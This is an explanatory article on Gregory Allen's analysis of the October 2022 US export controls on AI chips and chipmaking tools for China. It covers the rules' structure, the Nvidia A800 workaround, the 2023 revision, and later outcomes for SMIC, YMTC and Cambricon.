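# Gregory Allen on the October 2022 US Chip Export Controls: His CSIS Analysis and ChinaTalk Conversations

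## Why did Allen think the United States acted against all of China and not only its military?

On 7 October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration announced new limits on sales of artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductor technology to China. The rules cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from the software, machines and machine parts that Chinese firms would need to make them. Earlier American chip restrictions had mostly applied to particular military buyers, but the October 2022 controls on AI chips covered every buyer in China, including private technology companies and American firms running data centres there. Gregory Allen, then an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published an early and influential explanation of the change. He argued that China had mixed its military and its commercial technology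 sector so thoroughly that restrictions on the military could work only if they covered the commercial sector too.

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, consists mostly of these calculations. Large models need thousands of chips working together, so the speed at which chips exchange data matters as well as the speed of each chip.

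Supplying such a chip takes four steps. A company such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, designs it. The designers use electronic design automation software to draw up blueprints for chips with tens of billions of transistors on every square inch of silicon. Three firms lead the market for this software, and all three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States. A factory then makes the chip. Many designers own no factory and hire a manufacturer, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. The factory needs highly specialised machines, and often the machine maker's engineers on site to repair them. Allen wrote in the CSIS paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that October, that every advanced chip factory in the world depended critically on American technology. He called such steps "chokepoints", meaning steps that one country or a few firms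 control and that others cannot easily replace.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces export controls. To export a controlled product, a seller must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS may refuse. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations, and it usually refuses licences for exports to them. When Allen wrote, roughly 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations were on BIS's lists of restricted parties. For the most advanced AI chips, the new controls made it almost irrelevant whether a buyer was on a list, because any sale to China now needed a licence. Officials had told sellers to expect a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse unless it saw a strong reason to approve. Allen described this legal requirement for a licence as a ban in practice.

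### Allen and the places where he spoke

Before joining CSIS, Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Department's office for bringing AI into the armed forces. He oversaw the department's AI strategy and often took part in diplomatic engagements, according to *Gregory Allen Bio* (2023), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He joined CSIS in April 2022 to direct its project on AI governance (CSIS, 2022), six months before the controls. His account of the administration's motives is therefore an informed interpretation from outside the government.

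By 2023 Allen was running the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies at CSIS, and The Wire China's *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (2023) introduced him as one of Washington's most influential analysts of the chip controls. He was a senior advisor at CSIS when he gave the Senate his testimony *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), but he has since left. *Mr. Gregory Allen*, his speaker profile for the SEMICON Taiwan trade fair in September 2026, lists him as founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies.

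ChinaTalk is Jordan Schneider's podcast and newsletter on China, technology and American policy. Allen appeared on it on 22 September 2022, about two weeks before the controls. CSIS published his paper in October, and on 7 November he discussed the new rules on its podcast, *The Truth of the Matter*. That episode appears in Podknife's listing *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). He returned to ChinaTalk on 3 December 2024 and 16 January 2025 to talk about later rounds of controls; Play Podcasts' *ChinaTalk* listing gives both dates.

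Allen's case for a countrywide rule is in the CSIS paper, because other people explained the October 2022 controls to ChinaTalk's audience when they were new. Schneider's guest for the first episode on them, the *EMERGENCY PODCAST* of 9 October 2022, was Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former BIS official. Schneider also had guests other than Allen in September 2023, when Huawei released an unexpectedly advanced phone chip, and in October 2023, when BIS revised the rules, as the episode descriptions on Play Podcasts show. Allen's September conversation on ChinaTalk gives the view of China he started from.

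### The conversation of September 2022

Schneider's co-host that day was Eric Lofgren of *Acquisition Talk*, a podcast about military procurement. In *China + AI = Military Advantage*, a partial transcript (Schneider and Zhang, 2023), Schneider began by asking which dates mattered for the People's Liberation Army and AI. Allen picked 2030. The Chinese government's 2017 national AI plan had set milestones of first matching the best in the world, then leading, and dominating the global industry by 2030. Allen thought China had essentially reached the first milestone on schedule.

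His evidence was China's share of the most highly cited AI research papers, the ones on which leading scholars build their next work. He said that, on current trends, China would take first place that year or the next. He called all such measures imperfect, and he did not treat China's progress as a simple loss for the United States. A paper from Tsinghua University had found that about half of the most highly cited papers with Chinese authors also had co-authors from outside China, and Allen said that American research gained a good deal from the collaboration. Lofgren's written summary, Acquisition Talk's *Military uses of AI/ML in China and the United States*, instead presents the joint papers as a worrying sign of technology transfer. In the transcript, which is the better guide to what Allen said, he worries that some of the Chinese organisations doing first-rate research were also deeply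 involved in military work and in surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where the state represses its Uyghur population. An American might know a company as an ordinary commercial business and never learn of its ties to the army.

Lofgren then questioned whether China's enormous stores of consumer and surveillance data help an army. Allen largely shared this doubt. Oil can become petrol and many other things, he said, but a mass of Chinese facial recognition data "doesn't necessarily help you build a missile guidance system." He argued that commercial firms help the military by increasing the supply of skilled workers. On this account, even a firm with no defence contracts adds to military capacity, because thriving businesses in facial recognition, social media or finance lead universities to train more graduates in machine learning, whom the military and its suppliers can then hire.

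In the war in Ukraine, civilian products reached the battlefield more directly, with little change. According to Acquisition Talk's summary of Allen's remarks, commercial satellite companies were using machine learning to sort images that had once required large numbers of analysts, and Ukraine was using commercial language software on intercepted, unencrypted Russian communications to find targets quickly. A ban on a particular chip might interrupt this kind of use, because the software needs chips to run, but it would have a much smaller and slower effect on the supply of trained engineers.

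Allen also said that while he was at the Pentagon, the Defense Department proposed talks with China on reducing the risks of military AI, and "the Chinese always refused that overture." He worried that one side might mistake a technical fault for an attack, as nearly happened with nuclear warning systems in the Cold War. At United Nations discussions in Geneva in 2018, China's foreign ministry said it would support a ban on using autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But Allen warned that the ministry does not always speak for the army, which belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government. Meanwhile, Chinese arms makers were advertising drones that they said could find and attack targets without further human intervention. Unofficial meetings between academics gave little more assurance, because some of the Chinese academics were serving generals.

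This bears on the later argument for a countrywide rule, because a government that wants to sell chips to civilians but not to soldiers needs some way to check who ends up with them. In Allen's experience, the Chinese military would not discuss even accidents. Yet in September he still spoke of finding the right balance between cooperation and security, and he described American policy on Nvidia's processors as an attempt to keep them from Russia and from "military end-users in China". That description was going out of date as the episode appeared, since Nvidia and AMD had disclosed on 1 September that the Commerce Department was restricting sales of their top chips to China as a whole.

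### The argument of the CSIS paper

In October Allen called the new policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations." He explained its breadth by saying that the leaders of both countries, including Xi Jinping, believed whoever leads in AI will have a decisive advantage in military and economic power. China was already a leader in AI research, business and military uses, so access to the best chips was a security question whoever the buyer was.

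Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China makes commercial technology available to its military. Allen wrote in the CSIS paper that the policy serves to give the army constant access to the best commercial AI and to tie it closely to commercial industry. The United States had long been willing to restrict sales to China's military but much less willing to hurt Chinese business. Allen argued that, because of military-civil fusion, it could no longer restrict sales to the military without also hurting business. One of his examples was Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. Its customers included companies that the US government had blacklisted for supplying supercomputers to the military, yet Cambricon itself was not on the Entity List when the controls came out.

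Allen then cited an earlier export ban. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors, which are used in servers and supercomputers, to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales stopped, but shell companies, which exist mainly to hide the real buyer, kept buying the chips and passing them on. The university used the latest Xeons, which the ban covered, to build new supercomputers that ranked among the best in the world. Allen judged the ban "completely ineffective" against indirect sales. He added that people who had examined Chinese military equipment of all kinds found it extremely reliant on American chips.

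Allen presented his conclusion from these premises as a message from the administration to Beijing, though the words were his own and not an official's. If China's policy is fusion, the message went, the only realistic way to keep American chips from its military is to end all sales to China, and the United States is now willing to do that. He also thought the administration had lost patience more generally. He listed industrial espionage, forced technology transfers, closed markets, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the development of autonomous weapons as provocations that had built up over decades. Several of these have no connection with military chips, and they would help to explain why the government became willing to accept the commercial cost of a broad ban, whatever it thought about fusion.

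Allen described what military-civil fusion is designed to achieve, but a policy's design is weak evidence of its results. The paper includes no estimate of how many Chinese technology companies supply the army, or how much of their computing power the army can use. Still, the argument holds even if fusion has not succeeded everywhere, as long as American sellers cannot tell which commercial customers will pass chips on to the army. The Xeon episode is good evidence that they cannot.

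### Does the Xeon case support a countrywide ban?

The 2015 failure may have happened because nobody can enforce a ban on military buyers in a country where they can hide among thousands of civilian ones. Or the ban may have been enforceable, but BIS lacked the staff, intelligence and speed to enforce it. Allen's conclusion holds only if the first explanation accounts for most of the failure, but his paper also contains a good deal of support for the second.

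Allen wrote that Chinese organisations could replace one shell company with another in days or weeks. BIS had been so slow to add names to the Entity List that Congress and the White House were both frustrated, and it had failed to add Cambricon in time for the announcement. BIS's budget had grown, but most of the new money went to unrelated duties, such as regulating exports of small firearms. Allen wanted more staff for the bureau, more help from the intelligence agencies and a faster listing process. Each of these measures would also have strengthened the narrow ban of 2015, though no one knows how well the ban would have worked with them.

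Still, a wider ban changes the enforcer's task. Under the 2015 rule, an honest distributor could legally sell a Xeon to a Chinese company, and any later transfer took place inside China, where US officials couldn't see it. To catch diversion, BIS had to find out who the buyer was acting for. Under the October 2022 controls, sending an advanced AI chip to China without a licence is illegal, whoever ordered it. The wider ban also removes the large legal stock of chips in China that shell companies could draw on. A list of banned companies is also slow to update. A second set of rules, announced the same day, allowed the Commerce Department to block exports to any Chinese organisation within about 60 days. Allen welcomed this as a great improvement, but he thought a new shell company could be set up in days or weeks. If those figures are right, the list will always lag behind new shell companies,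 and more money for BIS would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

The wide ban could not eliminate shell companies, because they could move abroad. The rules applied to American-owned businesses inside China but not to Chinese-owned businesses in, for example, India. In the CSIS paper, Allen described a scenario in which several Chinese cloud companies bought 10 per cent more AI chips than they needed for dozens of data centres outside China and smuggled the surplus home. BIS would then have to watch warehouses and data centres in many countries with the same small staff, and the ban had raised the price that smugglers could get. Allen wrote that the bureau's work had become "exponentially more difficult".

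The products are also only loosely comparable. Xeons are ordinary server processors sold in large numbers through many resellers. The chips above the 2022 performance threshold were a small part of the market, and buyers who wanted to train large models needed thousands of them. That ought to make large diversions easier to notice under either a narrow or a wide ban. The Xeon case is therefore a strong reason to distrust a narrow ban run by a weak agency, but it gives much less reason to expect a wide ban run by the same agency to succeed.

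### The official reasons

BIS's own reasons, given in its announcement of 7 October 2022, were mostly military. The bureau said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve military planning and autonomous military systems, and to commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said he wanted to keep sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services. Allen's argument is consistent with these reasons, because military-civil fusion explains why BIS restricted the whole country when its stated concern was the military.

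But three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason. In a speech on 16 September, he said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain basic technologies. It had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Observers took this as the thinking behind the controls. Schneider published his interview with Wolf under the title *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. A year later, according to the episode description on Play Podcasts, he asked Kurt Campbell, the White House's Asia coordinator, whether that was still the aim.

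Allen's paper also contains a second rationale, that the United States wanted the largest possible lead over China, although he did not separate it from the first. That goal would explain a countrywide rule without any argument about shell companies or the Xeon case, because Chinese civilian industry would be part of the target. Allen wrote that the administration "believes the hype" about AI and its importance for national security, and he inferred this partly from how it had set the performance limit for chips. Officials intended to keep that limit fixed while the rest of the world advanced, so that China would fall further behind each year. He also thought the rules on manufacturing equipment were meant to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached, which went beyond the older American policy of staying two generations ahead.

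Concern about chips reaching the Chinese military does not easily explain these features. A government worried only about diversion would want a wide ban, but it would have no special reason to damage factories that make memory chips for phones. Military-civil fusion therefore explains why the United States stopped distinguishing between Chinese buyers of AI chips, but it explains the policy as a whole less well. In March 2023, Schneider and a panel of chip analysts were still debating the "true intentions" of the controls, according to the episode's entry on Play Podcasts. The possibilities they considered ranged from constraining China's military to crippling manufacturing in its wider economy.

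## How do the four restrictions work together?

Part of the policy became public five weeks before the announcement of 7 October. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this late on 31 August in a filing to the financial regulator, which Mejia quotes in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. (Allen dates the disclosure to 1 September.) Nvidia warned that it might lose up to $400 million of sales. AMD received a similar order for its MI250 chip but could still sell the weaker MI100 in China, according to McGregor (2022) in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

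BIS had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. BIS rarely uses these letters, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). As well as current chips, Nvidia's letter covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Reporters had at first assumed that the restriction applied only to current Nvidia and AMD chips.

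### The objection and Allen's reply

Critics argued that the ban would end up helping Chinese chip designers, according to Allen's CSIS paper. They said these designers could not win customers at home because Nvidia's and AMD's chips were faster, and without customers they could not earn the money or build the user base they needed to catch up. The ban would force Chinese data centres to spend their Nvidia budgets on Chinese chips instead. This would hurt China's AI companies for a while but strengthen its chip designers.

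Allen cites an estimate by Fubon Securities that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, and he attributes much of this to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. CUDA makes it much easier to write programs that run many calculations at once, and it keeps software compatible between old and new chips. Customers who leave Nvidia have to solve again many hard problems that CUDA has already solved, after billions of dollars of investment by Nvidia and its customers. Few Chinese companies had reason to do this while they could buy Nvidia's chips. A ban would give them all a reason at once, and a Chinese alternative to CUDA might later compete with Nvidia in other countries too. Allen thought fear of such a competitor helped to explain why Nvidia's share price fell so far in September.

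Allen agreed with the critics that banning only chip sales made no sense, and he concluded that the September disclosure had shown only part of the plan. A Chinese designer that takes over Nvidia's customers still needs a factory to make its chips. It can hire one abroad, use a Chinese factory with imported machines, or wait for a Chinese factory equipped with Chinese machines. Allen replied that the October 2022 controls block all three routes.

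### AI chips

The ban on chip sales relies on the American lead in chip design. In Allen's summary, it applies only to chips that both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Allen explained that the second condition, on interconnect speed, identifies chips designed to work together in the data centres that train and run large AI models. China could still buy powerful processors for single machines, such as games consoles.

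His interconnect figure matches the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published, but his processing figure is a simplification. The rule multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and sets the limit at 4,800. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a plain count of operations would depend on the length of the numbers. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Allen's figure is therefore right for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, but is only half the limit for 8-bit arithmetic.

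If a chip can work at several precisions, its highest score counts. The calculation uses the manufacturer's best advertised performance but leaves out gains from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The interconnect figure adds up traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections, except those to its working memory.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the limit. The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same score. Nvidia advertises twice the speed with sparsity, but the rule doesn't count the increase. The A100's links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the interconnect limit, so the chip meets both conditions and needs a licence. BIS seems to have drawn the limits around the A100, as the August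 letter had suggested.

A second test, based on use, requires sellers to get a licence even for weaker chips if they know the chips will go into a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold at their top speed of 19.5 trillion operations per second each. Without this test, a buyer could legally make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. But the test applies only if the seller knows how the chips will be used, and a buyer can avoid it by spreading them over a larger space.

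### Design software and foreign factories

Chinese chip factories were well behind the best foreign ones, so a Chinese designer with a competitive AI chip would want to have it made abroad. The controls block this route by restricting the use of American factory machines and of design software from the three American market leaders, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics (which belongs to Siemens of Germany). Refusing to sell the software would achieve little by itself, because Chinese companies could pirate it or keep using copies they already owned. But Allen argued that they could not then have the resulting designs made outside China.

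The legal tool for this is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a Chinese company uses American software to design an AI chip above both limits and wants a factory in Taiwan to make it, the company needs a US licence even to send the production design out of China. If it sends the design without a licence, nobody who receives it may lawfully do anything further with it.

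Now suppose the company avoided American software altogether. The Taiwanese factory still makes the chip with machines based on American technology, which is enough for the rule to bring the finished chip under US law, even if no American company has designed, sold or shipped it. If the factory knows the chip is going to China, it needs a licence from BIS, which will apply a presumption of denial. A factory that went ahead without one would risk losing its supply of American machines, which Allen described as irreplaceable, at least for now. On 8 October Taiwan's government signalled that its companies would comply.

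Stricter terms apply to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List. Chips for them need a licence regardless of performance. Allen wrote that all organisations on the Entity List would lose the ability to have any chips made abroad, but the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the new terms only to these 28. He described them as chip design and supercomputing organisations, but the published list also includes several universities and surveillance companies such as Dahua. He compared the new terms to earlier restrictions that had forced HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, out of the market for several years.

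The critics are still partly right. A designer outside the group of 28, such as Cambricon, could still have a chip made in Taiwan if the chip stayed below one of the two limits. It could then sell that chip to customers who had lost access to the A100 and spend the income on its next design. Allen wanted BIS to close this gap by putting every Chinese AI chip designer on the Entity List.

The faster 60-day procedure for blocking individual buyers covers cases that a performance limit would miss. It uses the Unverified List, which names organisations that the US government has not been able to confirm are what they claim to be, and which may later be moved to the Entity List. Exporters can no longer use licence exemptions for companies on the Unverified List.

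### Chipmaking machines

A chip designer shut out of foreign factories could use old or pirated software and have its chips made in China. Allen noted that Huawei had announced such a plan for HiSilicon that year. The restriction on chipmaking machines is meant to block this route, and it relies on American dominance in many categories of these machines.

Some advanced machines now need a licence whoever the buyer in China is. They include equipment that fills extremely narrow gaps in a chip with metal and leaves no voids. For everything else, the controls depend on what the factory makes:

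| Type of chip | Use | The factory is covered if it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculation | Chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | Chips at 18 nanometres half-pitch or below |
| NAND | Long-term storage | Chips with 128 layers or more |

The figures in nanometres refer to generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more advanced generations. "Non-planar" refers to the shape of the transistor, the switch that chips are built from. In older chips, the channel that carries the current lies flat. In a FinFET (fin field-effect transistor), it stands up like a fin, and the gate that controls the current wraps around three sides of it, so less current leaks through when the switch is off. Allen described the limit for logic chips as a limit on FinFET equipment, but the rule's wording also covers the next design, in which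 the gate surrounds the channel completely.

Allen wrote that once a factory makes chips beyond any of these limits, the restrictions on it extend past advanced machines to more widely used equipment, such as inspection and measurement tools. The rule's text is broader still and covers any item subject to US export controls, so an ordinary spare part could need a licence. A supplier that doesn't know what a factory makes still needs a licence for a somewhat shorter list of chipmaking items. BIS softened the terms for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries, and considers their applications case by case. Allen expected this to help win over South Korea, whose companies had invested heavily in plants in China.

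The October 2022 controls also restrict the help that factories get from their suppliers' engineers. "US persons", which legally include American citizens and companies, need a licence to supply or service equipment for a covered factory, or to arrange for someone else to supply it. This applies even to equipment that is otherwise outside US export law, so an American engineer needs a licence to repair a foreign machine on a 14-nanometre production line in China.

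BIS drew this power from a law on support for weapons of mass destruction. Earlier limits on US persons generally applied only if they knew their work contributed to a forbidden use. BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made it hard to tell whether work did so, and it now required a licence even when the person could not find out what the chips were for.

The restrictions on machines took effect on 7 October, the day they were announced, and those on US persons took effect five days later. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended this haste in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

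### Components for Chinese machine makers

China could still try to build the machines itself. To prevent this, the controls require a licence for American components that will go into chipmaking equipment in China. Allen thought the United States had its most durable advantage here. Without American parts, he wrote, Chinese firms would have to repeat seven decades of work by the US semiconductor industry. He described the restriction as covering goods on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the products with specific export controls. The rule again covers more than that, applying to any item subject to US export law if the supplier knows it is for such equipment.

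Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, described the same structure on ChinaTalk in October 2022, starting instead from weapons. Modern weapons require advanced computing, he said, and advanced computing requires advanced chips. The chips require particular machines and software, which require the services of Americans. He added that most uses of everything in this chain are commercial.

But the critics' argument applies again at every step down the chain. If American machines or components disappear from the Chinese market, the Chinese companies that make them gain customers they never had. There is no further restriction below the components, so at that level Allen's reply rests on his judgement that the work is too hard for China to do in any useful time. The paper gives no estimate of how long it would take. Allen's reply also depends on other countries, because a foreign supplier that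 used no American technology or staff could fill many of the gaps. Allen called the controls fundamentally unilateral and wrote that they would need support from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

### The A800 and the revision of October 2023

The interconnect condition soon proved to be a weakness. In November 2022, the Reuters reporter Lee (2022) found Chinese server makers advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800, as described in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. According to a Chinese distributor's specifications, it exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600. Its other main specifications were the same or almost the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800 therefore had the same processing score of 4,992, above the limit of 4,800.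 But the chip limits covered only chips that met both the processing and interconnect conditions, so the A800 needed no licence under them because its links were slower.

Nvidia told Lee that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. The rule required this, because it applies to the speed a chip could be programmed to reach as well as the speed at which it is sold. Nvidia also said that production had begun in the third quarter. The company had known since the August letter that the government would consider processing and interconnect speed together, so it had at least six weeks' warning of how the published test would work.

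Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the A800's slower links a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. But a program that fits on one chip would run just as fast on an A800, and customers could still train large models on many A800s, though less efficiently. Allen had explained the interconnect condition as a way to exempt games consoles, but in practice it also exempted a chip for data centres, the policy's target.

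Sales of chips like the A800 also made the first year of the controls a poor test of both the critics' prediction and Allen's answer to it. Chinese companies that bought the A800 kept using CUDA, and Nvidia kept much of the revenue that the critics had expected to go to Chinese rivals.

BIS released a revision on 17 October 2023 that dropped interconnect speed as a condition, and it took effect a month later. According to the National Law Review, a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old processing limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is roughly its processing performance for its size. The A800's score of 4,992 was now enough on its own to require a licence. The South China Morning Post's *US blocks AMD from selling AI chip tailored for China without licence* reported that the revised controls restricted this chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the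 2022 rule. Nvidia later developed weaker products for China.

The density limit addresses a different workaround, in which a manufacturer sells several smaller chips, each below the processing limit, that together match the power of one banned chip. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS wanted to prevent this and also added a second category for less powerful chips that could still help to train large AI systems. The revision excludes some high-end gaming chips directly, so BIS no longer needed interconnect speed to tell them apart from chips for data centres.

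BIS also extended the chip controls to many more countries. In most of these, it would presume that a licence should be granted unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. This ownership test began to address the gap Allen had seen in October 2022 concerning foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

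## What effects did Allen expect, and what happened?

In his 2022 CSIS paper, Allen wrote that the administration was trying to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line and YMTC's most advanced memory plants out of business, along with the roughly 28 listed chip design and supercomputing organisations. His own forecasts were more careful. He thought SMIC and YMTC might have to slow or halt production without American spare parts and engineers. Even if they kept going, he wrote, other Chinese factories were unlikely to join them soon. He called the rules "a devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips, but noted that China had seen the restrictions coming and was buying machines far faster than its chip market required. He could not yet tell what difference the stockpile would make.

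### SMIC and YMTC

According to Allen, SMIC reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. The controls cut its 14-nanometre line off from American machines, but SMIC continued advanced production. On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. The analysis firm TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process.

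In July 2022, three months before the controls, TechInsights reported that a bitcoin-mining machine contained a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Allen's paper therefore put SMIC's starting point too low. Many people in Washington took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. It shows that the controls did not push SMIC backwards and that SMIC could move from a simple chip to a complex one while they were in force, but not that SMIC invented the process under them.

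SMIC has moved more slowly since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, describes Huawei as stuck on processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and at 5 in 2020, so the lag is still six to eight years. In another Epoch AI study, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) attribute the lag to export controls on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. They do not expect Chinese versions of the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, until after 2030. But the Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019, so SMIC would probably face many of its present limits even without the October 2022 controls.

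YMTC also kept advancing its memory chips. TechInsights found a 232-layer YMTC chip on sale in late 2022 and one with about 270 layers in early 2025, both above the control limit of 128. The company did suffer commercially. Apple shelved a plan to use YMTC chips in iPhones sold in China in October 2022, and BIS put YMTC on the Entity List that December. Allen also forecast that others would not soon join the two companies, but by early 2025 CXMT, a Chinese maker of short-term memory, was selling 16-nanometre-class chips.

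### The stockpile and the allies

SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, put equipment sales in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. Sales therefore rose 75 per cent over roughly the first two years of the controls. The figures show that factories in China had a long time to buy equipment, but not how much of it reached SMIC's advanced lines, because they include foreign-owned plants and machines for older chips, which remained legal to sell.

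One reason was that the United States had acted alone. Allen had named dependence on allies as a weakness of the policy, and he returned to it in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a March 2023 CSIS paper he wrote with Emily Benson. They estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. With American firms gone from the Chinese market, Dutch and Japanese firms might have found it worth spending billions to develop substitutes. The Netherlands and Japan also made more than 99 per cent of the world's lithography scanners and steppers in 2019.

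In late January 2023, both governments agreed to join the controls. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding" because details remained open. All sides kept quiet about it, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. Allen and Benson worked out its likely contents from the American rules and Dutch law. Their sources confirmed that it covered advanced lithography and included a promise not to fill the gaps left by American sellers. They inferred that the lithography restrictions would start at argon fluoride immersion machines, the generation just below EUV.

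They were mostly right. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered newer immersion machines, but not two older models that can also help make advanced chips. Chinese buyers had almost eleven months between the American announcement and the Dutch rules. China's share of system sales at ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling earlier orders for older kinds of chip production. That may well be true, in which case part of the surge came from a backlog rather than a reaction to the controls.

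US allies cooperated, as Allen had hoped, but late and only partly. In November 2026, US senators were still proposing to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

State money also helps explain why China's advanced factories survived. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and gave it a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The controls probably made Beijing more willing to spend.

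### The listed companies

Hygon, a processor designer among the 28 organisations under the strictest terms, increased its revenue from 5.1 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.2 billion in 2024. Under those terms, such companies lost access to foreign factories but could still sell to Chinese customers, who had fewer foreign chips to choose from.

Allen used Cambricon as an example of how slowly BIS added names to the Entity List. He wrote that its listing would be no surprise, and BIS listed it in December 2022, about ten weeks after the controls. BIS took until October 2023 to list Biren and Moore Threads, two other well-known Chinese developers of advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records the addition of the two developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

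Cambricon also survived being added to the Entity List. Its sales were flat in 2023, but in the first half of 2025 it reported a profit and revenue of 2.88 billion yuan, more than 40 times the figure of a year earlier. This looks like what critics of the chip ban predicted in 2022, that Chinese designers would gain Nvidia's customers. The worldwide boom in AI spending and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips also contributed, and the published results do not separate their effects from the ban's.

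The ban on foreign manufacturing also had a serious leak. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Huawei had been under separate US restrictions since 2019. Its early AI chips are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make on their own.

### Chinese buyers outside China

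The first weakness Allen listed was that Chinese cloud firms might smuggle chips home from their data centres abroad. The headquarters test that BIS introduced in November 2023 partly addressed this risk, but the test's status later became uncertain. The Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

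For about a year, some sellers may have acted as if the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reported questions over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that the requirement had applied all along. BIS also let data centres keep using, until further notice, chips they had received without a valid licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. BIS's written rules had largely fixed the weakness Allen identified, but a later administration's decision brought it back.

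Chinese companies could also use the chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power in a foreign data centre over the internet, which Allen's scenario left out. BIS restricted this only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and linked data centres count together. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, and it formally repeals most of the AI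 Diffusion Rule.

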